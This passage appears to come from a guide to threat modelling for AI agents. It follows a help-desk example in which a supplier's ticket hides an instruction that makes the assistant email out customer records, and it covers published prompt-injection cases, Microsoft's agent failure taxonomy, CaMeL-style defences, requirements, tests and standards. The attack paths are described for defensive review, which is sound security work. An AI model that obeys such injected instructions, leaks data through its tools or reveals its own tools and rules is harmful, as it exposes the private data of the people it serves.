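The reviewer then attaches evidence to TL-31. F-01 alone is weak evidence because it is an argument about a draft. ATLAS has a much closer case, AML.CS0039, from research on a product made by the software company Atlassian. In the attack, as Willison (2025) summarises it, an outsider submits a malicious support ticket, an employee uses an AI tool on it, and an instruction hidden in the ticket runs with the employee's internal access. According to PromptRiskDB, the instruction made the agent collect the details of other tickets and post them in a reply, where the researchers could read them. The help-desk team had already identified this route for leaking data when it asked how a supplier might get past the address check.

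According to PromptRiskDB, researchers in another ATLAS case, AML.CS0037, got an agent to retrieve all the customer records in a Salesforce system. The case supports the library entry's estimate of impact, but not its entry point.

ATLAS also has a matching technique, AML.T0086, which covers the use of an agent's tools to send data to an attacker. PromptRiskDB lists the technique's maturity as "realized", but the reviewer should grade TL-31 "demonstrated". The technique covers malicious tools as well as legitimate tools misused through an injected instruction, so a theft through a fake tool could justify the "realized" grade. TL-31 covers only legitimate tools, and its closest case is a demonstration by researchers.

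The finished entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and title | TL-31: An outsider's text makes an agent send private data out through a tool |
| Preconditions | In one session, the agent can read text that outsiders influence, read private data, and call a tool that delivers data to a place outsiders can see |
| Entry point | Any source that outsiders can write to, directly or through another system |
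| Path | Source, prompt, model, data tool, prompt, outbound tool, outsider |
| Impact | Disclosure of any data the agent can read |
| Controls | Program code restricts recipients; the program withdraws data tools while an outsider's text is in the prompt; the log links each tool call to the documents in the prompt |
| Evidence | Demonstrated: AML.CS0039. Argued from a design: F-01 |
| Related entries | TL-09; ATLAS AML.T0086; OWASP T2 and T6 (version 1.1) |
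| Owner | The security reviewer, by name |
| Dates | Created October 2026; next check April 2027 |

The last step is to notify the owners of other systems that meet the preconditions. This requires an inventory that records, for each system, whose text it reads, what private data it can reach and how it can send data out. The recruitment assistant meets all three conditions. A tool that summarises suppliers' invoices and cannot call other tools doesn't meet the conditions for TL-31, but its owner should check TL-09 if its answers can load images.

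The notice should ask each owner to reply by a set date. An owner who says the entry does not apply should give the reason, such as "this system cannot send email", because the answer will change if someone adds an email tool.

### How Microsoft revised its taxonomy

An entry's evidence goes out of date, and so does the choice of entries. Microsoft's taxonomy of the ways an AI agent can fail shows what a revision can involve. For version 1.0, in April 2025, Microsoft's red team analysed "current and envisaged future" systems, according to *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. The team drew on interviews with practitioners, threat modelling across the company and some early experience, so much of the taxonomy was a forecast.

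Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) announced version 2.0 of the taxonomy in June, after the company's red team had spent a year attacking working agents. Three changes in technology also prompted the revision. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, spread rapidly after its launch in January 2026, and a security audit soon found 512 vulnerabilities in it. MCP became the usual way to connect models to tools, and 99 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in MCP software appeared in 2025. Agents that operate a computer through its screen moved from research into products.

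Microsoft added seven failure modes:

| New failure mode | What happens | Help-desk draft |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A third party's plugin, tool or prompt template contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Only if the team connects an outside tool |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal | Yes, through the supplier's ticket |
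| Inter-agent trust escalation | An agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the coordinating agent does not check | No, it works alone |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Images or hidden text on a screen contain instructions that people do not notice | No, it does not operate a screen |
| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session biases later steps, though no single step looks wrong | Yes, because a ticket stays in the prompt |
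| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker plants instructions in a tool's description, or uses one server to override another | Only if the team connects an outside tool |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules | Yes, because nothing limits what it can disclose |

Capability disclosure is one example of why testing changed the list. A leaked system prompt is mostly an embarrassment in a chatbot, but Microsoft found that many of its most damaging attacks on agents depended on first learning how the system worked, often just by asking it. The help-desk team had no scenario for this. A supplier could file a ticket that makes the assistant email him a list of its tools, then use the tools' exact names in a second ticket.

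Testing also supported some of the forecasts. Version 1.0 already included attacks that bypass human approval, and the red team exploited this failure more consistently than any other. In several tests, the attack went from an outside input to a serious result with no human action beyond starting the agent. Memory poisoning was also common, and the testers often combined it with instructions hidden in outside content.

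Microsoft rates the frequency of these results as "high" or "very high" but gives no counts or list of the systems it tested, so readers can't calculate failure rates. It also writes that testing falsified some of its predictions, but the announcement doesn't identify them or describe any deletions. Other teams could have used that information to shorten their own lists. When the help-desk company revises an entry, it should record what it removed and why.

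### Keeping the library usable

Even carefully edited lists contain duplicates. OWASP puts "agent hijacking", in which an agent takes in an attacker's text and acts on it, under both tool misuse (T2) and goal manipulation (T6). In Microsoft's new list, instructions hidden in a tool's description fit both supply chain compromise and MCP abuse. If two teams file such findings under different headings, each threat looks rarer than it is, and a new control may reach only half of the affected entries. The owner should choose one main entry and have the other refer to it.

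A partial revision can leave contradictions. OWASP's version 1.1 contains a supply-chain threat, T17, but earlier in the same chapter OWASP still says it has not added one because its list for language-model applications covers the subject. Anyone who changes an entry should search the rest of the library for statements about it.

A threat library should store the edition with every outside identifier, as in "LLM08:2025", because an identifier's meaning can change when a public list is updated. In OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications, LLM03 was supply chain and LLM08 was vector and embedding weaknesses. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) lists LLM03 as excessive agency and LLM08 as hidden context exposure. A finding from last year labeled only "LLM08" now points to the wrong risk.

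ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, is a useful example of how to handle larger changes. In April 2026, MITRE split the tactic "defense evasion" into "stealth" and "defense impairment". MITRE's *Updates* (2026) gave transition guidance and a machine-readable list of changes. MITRE's *Version History* links to preserved copies of earlier versions, so readers can look up what an old reference meant. The October 2026 release restored a technique that had last appeared in version 11. A company should likewise mark an old entry as retired, keep its text and never reuse its number.

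At five minutes each, ATLAS's 101 techniques would take more than eight hours to review, and a session may last only 90 minutes. The team should first remove entries whose preconditions the system doesn't meet, because those attacks cannot apply, however strong the evidence for them. If the list is still too long, the team can use ATLAS's maturity filter to start with threats that attackers have already used. However, a low maturity grade may only mean that nobody has tried the attack yet, and Baek and colleagues warn against confusing the range of known threats with the range that researchers have tested. The team should therefore return to the low-graded entries in a later session.

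Some findings are too sensitive to share. While F-01 is open, its record contains working directions for stealing a customer's data. The company can restrict the finding to the people who will fix it and let all its designers read the general entry, TL-31. But if the company has only one agent that reads tickets, even TL-31 would reveal which system is exposed. The reviewer should then privately warn the owners of affected systems at once and publish the entry after the fix. The same approach works for faults in a supplier's product, as with EchoLeak, which became public only after Microsoft had fixed it.

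Removing names does not always make a finding anonymous. An entry about "an agent that handles refunds for season tickets" may identify the only team that runs one. The people who worked on the system should read the entry before anyone outside the team does.

A good library can also narrow what reviewers look for. They may check a design against each entry and conclude that it is safe because nothing matched. Microsoft describes its taxonomy as a threat-modelling tool and "not a compliance checklist", and wants teams to ask whether each failure mode can occur, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) argues, by contrast, that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

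Participants can address both concerns by writing their own scenarios before they open the library, then using it to look for gaps. The library also needs entries for accidents, such as a procedure that loses its warning when software splits a page, since most public lists concentrate on attacks. Nouyep and colleagues reserve one risk in their catalogue, R0, for undocumented threats. The company could similarly record which findings matched no entry when the reviewers made them. If several reviews in a row produce no such findings, the library may be nearly complete for those systems, but it is at least as likely that the reviewers have stopped looking beyond it.

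## Turning findings into requirements and tests

Other teams can learn about the problem from the library entry, but the help-desk assistant can still email a customer record to a supplier. To close finding F-01, someone has to decide how to respond, write a requirement for what the system must do instead, and choose a test that would show whether the system meets it.

### Four possible decisions

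A team can respond to a finding by changing the design, adding a control, accepting the residual risk or dropping the feature. A design change removes a step from the attack path, for example by preventing the assistant from opening a customer record after it has read a supplier's ticket. A control keeps the step but restricts it, for example by having the email tool check each recipient.

Accepting a risk means deciding not to reduce it any further. The record should state who accepted the risk, why, and when that person will review it. The person needs authority over whatever the company could lose, so a developer can't accept a risk to customer records on the data owner's behalf. Nobody can accept a risk that breaks a "never do" boundary unless the group first changes the boundary.

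The head of the help desk settles the open question in F-01 by ruling that the assistant may not email suppliers. Employees will send those updates themselves, which will take half an hour a day in total for 15 updates at two minutes each. The email tool then no longer needs an exception for outside addresses, so the team can make it check recipients strictly. The team also changes the design so that the fix for F-01 doesn't depend on that check alone.

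A supplier's ticket can still make the assistant tell an employee something false, such as the wrong address for password resets. The scribe records this risk as F-05. The team can show the source beside each answer, but it can't remove the risk while the assistant reads tickets. The head of the help desk accepts the risk until April 2027.

### Wording a requirement

"The assistant must resist prompt injection" is too vague to build to or test. Two testers could disagree about whether the assistant meets it if one tries ten known attacks that all fail and the other writes an eleventh that works. Developers might add a filter, or a line in the prompt telling the model to be careful, but neither determines what happens when the model still follows malicious instructions in a ticket.

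A better requirement limits what the system can do even when the model is fooled, such as "The email tool rejects every recipient except an employee's personal mailbox." A programmer can build that, and it holds no matter how the supplier words his ticket.

AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* offers a general form for such requirements. Software checks every tool call against a written policy, using the identities of both the agent and the user, before running it. Identity checks alone still fail when a customer-support employee asks about the printer, so this assistant's policy must also depend on who wrote the text in the prompt.

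The team writes five requirements for the supplier's ticket:

| Requirement | Statement | Finding | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| REQ-01 | The email tool sends each message to one employee's personal mailbox, taken from the staff directory, and refuses every other recipient | F-01 | Email-tool developer |
| REQ-02 | Once a supplier's ticket or a customer record has entered the prompt, the program refuses all further record, email and memory calls until the employee starts a new session | F-01, F-04 | Lead developer |
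| REQ-03 | The chat window displays only images installed with it and never fetches one from an address in an answer | F-02 | Chat-window developer |
| REQ-04 | The log links every tool call, including refused ones, to the employee and to the documents then in the prompt, and the model cannot write to the log | F-03 | Operator |
| REQ-05 | The program runs no more than 20 tool calls for one question | F-04 | Lead developer |

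REQ-01 and REQ-02 overlap deliberately. If an employee copied a supplier's message into an internal page, the program would treat the text as the employee's own, so REQ-02 would not apply. The email tool would still reject the supplier's address.

The draft searches supplier tickets for every question, so under REQ-02 a stray ticket in the results would stop a support employee from looking up a customer. The program therefore has to leave tickets out of its first search and fetch them only when the employee asks for them. REQ-02 also means that support staff will need a new session for each customer.

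### Design patterns that limit injected text

REQ-02 applies a principle from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025): once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. They describe six ways to build an agent on this principle, each of which makes the agent somewhat less useful.

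| Pattern | How it works | Help-desk version | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | "I forgot my password" triggers a standard email | The assistant cannot answer from documents |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | The plan is "search tickets, then answer", so a ticket cannot add a record lookup | The plan cannot adapt, and a ticket can still alter the content of a planned call |
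| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a tightly limited result | Each ticket yields only "open" or "fixed" | Most of the detail disappears |
| Dual model | A model with tools never sees outside text, and a model without tools reads it | The first model asks the program to display "summary 1" without reading it | The first model cannot reason about what the ticket says |
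| Code then execute | The model writes a short program for the task before any outside text arrives | The program searches, summarises and displays | The model must be able to express the task as code in advance |
| Context minimisation | The program deletes text from the prompt once it has served its purpose | The program turns a question into a database query, then drops the question before the model writes its answer | Follow-up questions lose their context |

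CaMeL is the best-known version of the code-then-execute pattern. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) present it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose an employee asks what is wrong with the third-floor printer. A first model, which sees only her question, writes something like this:

```
ticket  = search_tickets("third-floor printer")
summary = reader("What is wrong with the printer?", ticket)
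show(employee, summary)
```

A special interpreter runs the program line by line. The "reader" is a second model with no tools, and its output goes into the variable `summary` without passing through the first model. The supplier's instruction arrives when line 1 runs, after the first model has finished planning, so it can corrupt the summary but can't add a line that looks up a customer.

A plan fixed in advance can still be unsafe if it uses data from the ticket. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to send a customer's details to "the address in the ticket". CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and the interpreter checks those labels against a security policy before each tool call. The supplier is not a permitted reader of the customer's details, so the interpreter blocks the email.

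Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while exposed to planted text meant to divert them. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantee in force, against 84 per cent for an undefended system. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, and somebody has to write the policies. The guarantee doesn't cover false statements in a summary, so F-05 would remain open under CaMeL too.

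The loss of performance is greater where an agent can't easily plan ahead. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes out every branch before it sees the screen, and the system keeps at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. An attacker can still change what is on the screen to make the agent take a branch that the plan allows but the user did not want.

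For the help-desk assistant, REQ-02 is cruder than CaMeL and much easier to build. Most printer questions need only the search tool. If employees find the refusals too frequent, the team could try CaMeL for the tasks that combine tickets with other tools.

### AIUC-1 and the OWASP crosswalk

A customer who asks whether the assistant is safe may not be satisfied with requirements the team wrote for itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents with about 50 requirements, and revises it every quarter. According to Schneider, an accredited auditor issues a one-year certificate, with a retest each quarter. Each requirement has a code and a list of evidence. The first item listed for B006, which covers preventing unauthorised agent actions, is a configuration showing which services the agent can reach.

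In May 2026, OWASP published a crosswalk between these requirements and its Agentic Top 10, which users can start from either list (OWASP, *AIUC-1*, 2026). The crosswalk marks a requirement as "primary" for a risk if it directly mitigates the core of that risk and "secondary" if it only supports other controls.

F-01 falls under two of the Top 10's risks, goal hijacking and tool misuse. Together they have ten primary requirements in the crosswalk, and B006 and D003 (restricting unsafe tool calls) appear under both. The crosswalk comes with a warning that it "identifies relevance, not sufficiency", so it would not be enough for the help-desk team to write "covered by B006 and D003" beside F-01. With the original draft, for example, the team could have produced a configuration that lists the mail server as an approved service, and the email tool would still have accepted the supplier's address.

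In another of Schneider's examples, the crosswalk links supply-chain risks to E006, which requires a company to vet its model providers. A team might cite E006 for an outside tool, but it doesn't require the company to vet the tool's author.

The crosswalk also lists eight gaps where OWASP's guidance calls for controls that AIUC-1 lacked or only partly covered. AIUC has since narrowed several of them. The table is based on Schneider's comparison with the July 2026 release. "Core" requirements apply by default, while "supplemental" ones are audited only if the company chooses to include them.

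| Gap | Coverage in May 2026 | In the July 2026 release | Still absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Communication between agents | None | Mutual authentication (core); signed messages (supplemental) | Protection against replayed messages |
| 2. Agent identity and containment | None | A verifiable identity for each agent; no silent inheritance of permissions (both supplemental) | Kill switches; containment of a running agent |
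| 3. Supply-chain attestation | Needed expansion | Code signing; detection of changed tool definitions (both supplemental) | Signed tool manifests; version control for prompts |
| 4. Cascading failures | None | Rate limits, transaction caps and automatic cut-offs for tool calls (core) | Isolation of planning from execution; caps on how far damage can spread |
| 5. Tool infrastructure | None | Registration of MCP servers; a log of every tool call (both core); records of delegation between agents (supplemental) | Checks that a tool does only what it advertises |
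| 6. Monitoring inside the agent's runtime | Needed expansion | Monitoring of agent actions (core); sandboxing and checks before execution (supplemental) | Schneider calls coverage partial but names no missing control |
| 7. Resource and cost abuse | Needed expansion | Quotas and time limits for each tool (core) | Cost governance; alerts for abnormal spending |
| 8. Fixed formats for inputs and outputs | Needed expansion | Validation of outputs (core); validation of data passing to and from MCP tools (supplemental) | Fixed formats between the agent and its model |

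The core requirement D003 supports REQ-05 because it now covers limits on tool calls. The standard's core log records the tool, its version and its parameters. REQ-04 goes further because an investigator also needs to know which documents were in the prompt. REQ-02 has no clear counterpart in the standard because it depends on labelling each passage with its source. Schneider places such labels under gap 3 but acknowledges that this is his own extension.

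He calls a control with no core requirement behind it a "compensating control" and advises teams to record which step of the attack tree it blocks. Otherwise, someone who later aligns the company's controls with the standard may remove it. His advice applies beyond AIUC-1, but he sells such assessments and benefits if attack trees remain necessary. The requirement codes also need checking before use, because the crosswalk still cites E007, which AIUC has since retired.

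It is too early to know how much an AIUC-1 certificate is worth. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* treats it as a claim that has yet to earn credibility through scrutiny. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's own team helps customers close gaps and then runs the technical tests before the final audit, so the publisher of the standard influences whether its customers pass. In October 2026, the American accountants' body AICPA joined AIUC in offering a certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. A well-known partner may win the certificate wider acceptance, but that would not show that certified agents leak less data.

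### Other standards and the law

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is closer in form to the help-desk team's list, because each entry is a statement a tester can check. OWASP was still drafting the standard in 2025, so a requirement that cites it should give the version as well as the entry number.

The US standards agency NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI through "overlays", which explain how to apply the controls to a particular kind of system. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed five overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. Teams can't comply with a concept paper, but the existing catalogue already covers least privilege and logging.

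National cybersecurity agencies have moved faster, and six of them published joint guidance on agents in May 2026. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes the guidance's advice to limit permissions to "the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed". A team can check the wording of its requirements against those three limits. For example, "The assistant may read customer records" sets no timeframe, whereas REQ-02 ends access as soon as a supplier's text arrives.

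Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre added interim guidance in August calling for tamper-proof logs and a way to halt agents immediately. AIUC-1 still doesn't require a kill switch, so a company could hold the certificate and fall short of the British guidance. Zuplo cites a survey by the software vendor Kiteworks in which 60 per cent of organisations could not quickly stop a misbehaving agent. Both companies sell products in this area, which is a reason for some caution about the figure.

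The EU AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to exploit weaknesses to alter their use, outputs or performance. The supplier's ticket is such an attempt, although the article doesn't mention prompt injection. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for some systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

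An assistant that answers questions about printers is probably not high-risk, but the company's recruitment assistant probably is, because the Act's list includes systems that screen job applicants. The list also includes systems for evaluating employees' performance, so the manager who wanted to use ticket summaries in a performance review could make the help-desk assistant high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that holds personal data in the EU to protect it, whether or not its assistant is high-risk.

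### Turning the scenario into a repeated test

A scenario already contains most of a test, because it names the source, the event, the conditions and the measure of success. For the supplier's ticket, the testers build a copy of the system and add an invented customer whose name and account number appear nowhere else. They then:

1. file a ticket with a hidden instruction to email that customer's record to an address they control
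2. sign in as a customer-support employee and ask about the printer
3. inspect all outgoing email and web requests for any part of the record
4. give the operator an hour to trace the attempt to the ticket
5. restore the index, the memory notes and the session to their original state.

Testers should count a failure when data leaves the system, regardless of whether the model's output looks suspicious, because the output may state that a record is being sent when no call is made, or omit any mention of a call that is made. They should also clear the agent's memory between runs, since a note saved in one run could affect the next and the runs would no longer be independent.

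The model's answers vary, so the testers repeat steps 1 to 3 and 5 many times. Suppose they see no failures in 300 independent runs. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the rate at which that chance drops to 5 per cent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99 per cent. A common shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean runs.

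Even with a success rate below 1 per cent, the supplier may succeed by trying repeatedly. At the upper bound, 300 attempts would give him a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. In the earlier attack-tree example, employees' ordinary printer questions gave him that many attempts in 20 working days.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one theft in 300 attempts at that rate |
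|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 26% |
| 17,500 | 0.017% | 5% |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or zero, but the test can't show that. One failure in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

These figures also hold only if the test resembles the attack. If the testers try 60 wordings five times each, and the model responds to a given wording the same way every time, they have 60 independent results instead of 300, and the bound rises to 4.9 per cent. The bound also does not cover a supplier who keeps rewriting his ticket until a version works.

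The test programme should also include ordinary questions, because an assistant that refuses every request would pass the security test. Running 200 everyday questions before and after implementing REQ-02 would show how much less help employees get as a result.

### When a structural check is better

REQ-01 concerns the email tool, so testers can check it without a language model. They replace the model with a short script that always makes the worst possible request, and see whether the program refuses. The script might ask the tool to write to:

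- the supplier's own address
- an outside address that contains the company's name
- the ticket system
- a mailing list
- a former employee
- two employees at once.

The program should refuse all six. Ordinary code gives the same result each time for the same input and settings, so each case needs only one run, and the tests take seconds. They also match the scenario's assumption that the model obeys every time. The tool might still accept a seventh kind of address, so a second developer should also read the code. Nobody can tell which tickets a language model will obey by reading the model, but the developer only has to check a comparison with the staff directory.

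A structural check is the better test whenever a requirement limits what software can do, as all five help-desk requirements do. When the outcome depends on what the model writes, a repeated test is better. F-05 needs repeated runs and a failure rate that someone is willing to accept, because no simple rule in code can decide whether an answer about password resets is true.

The team still needs the repeated test for the supplier's ticket, because a structural check covers only the routes that reviewers have thought of. A run with the real model might reveal that the program sends error reports containing the prompt to an outside company. The structural checks are worth running after every code change, and the full scenario is worth running before launch, after a change of model and whenever the assistant gains a tool.

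### From scenario to test in one table

A traceability table lets a reader follow each scenario to its tests and each test back to its scenario.

| Scenario | Finding and decision | Requirement | Test | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's ticket | F-01: drop supplier email and restrict recipients | REQ-01 | T-01: a script requests forbidden recipients | D003 |
| Supplier's ticket | F-01: change the design | REQ-02 | T-02: a script requests each tool after a ticket has entered the prompt | None; blocks step C of the attack tree |
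| Supplier's ticket | F-02: add a control | REQ-03 | T-03: answers contain image addresses in every format the window accepts, and a test server records any request | C006, in part |
| Supplier's ticket | F-03: add a control | REQ-04 | T-04: the operator traces a planted attempt within an hour | D003, in part |
| Supplier's ticket | F-04: add a control | REQ-05 | T-05: the record tool keeps failing, and the program stops after 20 calls | D003 |
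| Supplier's ticket | F-01 to F-04 together | REQ-01 to REQ-05 | T-06: the full scenario with the real model, 300 runs | B001 (adversarial testing) |
| False password-reset address | F-05: accept until April 2027 | None | T-07: repeated runs measure how often the assistant passes on the false address | None |

The table is most useful when someone wants to remove a requirement or test. A new developer who finds REQ-02 annoying and sees no AIUC-1 code beside it can use the row to find the attack path that the requirement blocks. If a row has no test, the team is trusting that the requirement is met without testing it. A test that belongs to no scenario may be checking something that no longer matters.

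### Failed tests and incidents

When a test fails, the team first has to find out whether the code violates a requirement or the requirements don't cover the danger. If T-01 fails because the email tool accepts a former employee's mailbox, the developer fixes the tool and reruns the test, and the review can stay closed. If T-06 fails while T-01 to T-05 all pass, the record got out through a route that nobody had traced. The reviewers should reopen F-01, trace the new route, add it to the attack tree and update the library entry.

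A requirement can also fail because people work around it. Employees tired of starting new sessions might paste a supplier's ticket into the chat window, where the program treats it as their own question. REQ-02 would still pass every test but protect much less than the team intended. The operator could check the log for long pasted passages, and if there are any, the team might reconsider a more flexible design such as CaMeL.

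Incidents should reopen the review whether or not an attacker caused them. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving AI agents, mainly for organisations that train or test agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. They count an attacker's injected instructions as instructions, so a theft through the supplier's ticket would not by itself be a control incident. If the assistant emailed a customer's record to a software vendor while trying to fix a sign-in problem, that could be one.

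The distinction helps investigators look for the right cause, but a company that reopened its review only for control incidents would ignore the supplier. The agencies also define near misses as events that did not become incidents but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A refused email from the help-desk assistant to an outside address would be worth treating as a near miss. REQ-01 worked, but something caused the model to attempt the email, and REQ-04 should let the operator find the document responsible. If that document was a ticket, REQ-02 should have blocked the call before it reached the email tool, so the team has a fault to find even though no data leaked.

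## How well such reviews work

The help-desk review produced five findings and five requirements, but nobody knows how many threats the reviewers missed. A company deciding whether to review its other agents the same way would want to know that and how long each useful finding took.

### What researchers can measure

Suppose five people spend three hours each reviewing a design and report 25 threats. Experts later accept 20 of them as real, and they know of 40 real threats in the design altogether.

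| Measure | Question | Answer in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | How many real threats does the review find per hour of work? | 20 ÷ 15 = 1.3 |
| Precision | What share of the reported threats are real? | 20 ÷ 25 = 80% |
| Recall | What share of the real threats does the review find? | 20 ÷ 40 = 50% |
| Agreement | Would other reviewers reach the same results? | Unknown without a second group |
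| Incidents avoided | How much harm did the review prevent? | Unknown without similar systems that nobody reviewed |

Experts can measure a review's precision by judging the threats the reviewers listed. Recall is harder to measure because it requires a complete list of the real threats. Nobody has one, so the experts use the best list they can write, and a threat that they and the reviewers both missed doesn't count against the review.

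Researchers have studied productivity, precision and recall for STRIDE. For AI agents, the closest they have come to measuring agreement is testing whether people agree on how severe a threat is once somebody else has found it. To count the incidents that reviews prevent, researchers would have to follow similar systems for years, some with reviews and some without. Companies may also review their riskiest systems first, so reviewed systems could have more incidents than the rest even if the reviews prevent many. Classroom experiments and studies of a single company can't settle whether reviews prevent incidents. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) note in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* that few studies analyse how threat modelling works in practice.

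### STRIDE in the classroom

The older baseline is *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015). According to the paper, nobody had previously measured how much effort STRIDE takes or how well it works. The researchers observed 57 master's students analysing a system that news publishers use to produce and sell digital editions. The students received about 50 pages of documentation, including architecture diagrams and 30 use cases.

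Each team drew a data flow diagram, wrote down its security assumptions, and then looked up which STRIDE categories apply to each type of element. A person outside the system, for example, is open to spoofing and repudiation, while a running program is open to all six categories. For each match, the team worked through a checklist of known threats and wrote a misuse case for each one that applied. The students used no threat modelling software.

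In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed an early design with no security controls. Three teams covered the whole system and seven covered parts of it. In the third year, 16 students analysed a similar system that already had sign-in and access controls, so the researchers could check whether the results also applied to a more developed design.

Scandariato and colleagues looked at valid threats per hour, incorrect threats and overlooked threats. They concluded that STRIDE is not difficult to learn or carry out, but is relatively time-consuming and leaves many threats undetected. The undetected threats are the more serious weakness because nobody will fix a threat that isn't on the list, whereas a false threat wastes only the time it takes to reject it.

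These students had not built the system and had to learn it from documents. A real review includes the designer, who can answer questions, and often a security specialist. But the students had chosen the course and were probably more motivated than engineers told to attend a review by their manager. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether another method would have missed fewer threats. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) reports similar figures for a variant applied to a diagram element by element, but cautions that the two studies' conditions differed too much for a direct comparison.

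Counting threats can also obscure how serious they are. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, compared two techniques in industry, one in which participants considered risk early in the analysis and one in which they left it until the end. They found no difference in productivity or in how soon participants discovered high-priority threats. But the participants who considered risk early found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether attacks were feasible. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. This gives the help-desk team some reason to trace the "never do" boundaries first, even if the final list is shorter.

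### Three newer methods on one company's system

The baseline predates language models. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested three methods designed for AI on an operating company's system in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*. The system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports tailored to each customer. It has 10 processes, 3 of which use language models, along with 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities.

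The researchers searched the literature in June 2025, got 337 results and narrowed them to eight suitable papers. From these they chose three methods:

- **The AI-as-a-Service framework** groups a system's assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats for each group.
- **ADMIn** starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- **ThreatFinderAI** adds AI components such as prompts to a data flow diagram. Its software then suggests threats from public sources, including MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's AI Exchange.

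The researchers applied each method to four processes that they describe as AI-aided, although they count only three language-model components in the system. They then matched the resulting threats to OWASP's ten risks for language-model applications. The last column of the table adds a help-desk scenario for each risk.

| OWASP risk | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI | Help-desk scenario |
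|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes | A supplier's ticket contains a hidden instruction |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes | An answer reveals a restricted page |
| Supply chain | No | No | No | The owner of an outside tool changes its description |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | A ticket gives a false password-reset address |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No | The chat window loads an image address containing a customer record |
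| Excessive agency | No | No | No | The email tool accepts any address |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No | A ticket makes the assistant reveal its instructions |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | A contractor copies the vectors |
| Misinformation | No | No | No | The assistant invents a refund rule |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes | The assistant retries a broken tool all night |

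Of the nine risks that applied, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each covered four, and the AI-as-a-Service framework covered three. If the same pattern held for the help-desk assistant, two of the methods would lead reviewers to the instruction hidden in the supplier's ticket, which starts the attack. None would lead them to ask why the email tool accepts any address or why the chat window loads outside images, the two flaws that make the attack damaging.

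Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues are particularly concerned about two gaps. None of the methods could represent dependencies such as outside software libraries, so nothing prompted users to ask who supplies them. The methods also gave little help with human behaviour. The researchers want future methods to show where a wrong answer could spread, who has to check it, and when overreliance on the model becomes a security problem.

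Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the results and rated each method. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven questions, including the one about the effort regular use would take. All three methods scored lowest on threats involving people. ADMIn lost marks partly because much of it concerns attacks on models, and the company rents its models from a provider. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". The developers also asked for templates, a short training session and a connection to the system they already use to track work.

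These ratings are first impressions, because the developers read about the methods without using them. The coverage results come from one system, and the researchers decided which threats matched which OWASP risks. A "yes" can mean a detailed threat or a vague one, and a "no" doesn't prove that a method missed a real fault, since the researchers had no independent list of the system's faults. The gaps in coverage of the supply chain and human behaviour are still worth acting on, because they follow from what users examine when they apply the methods.

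### Reviews drafted by a language model

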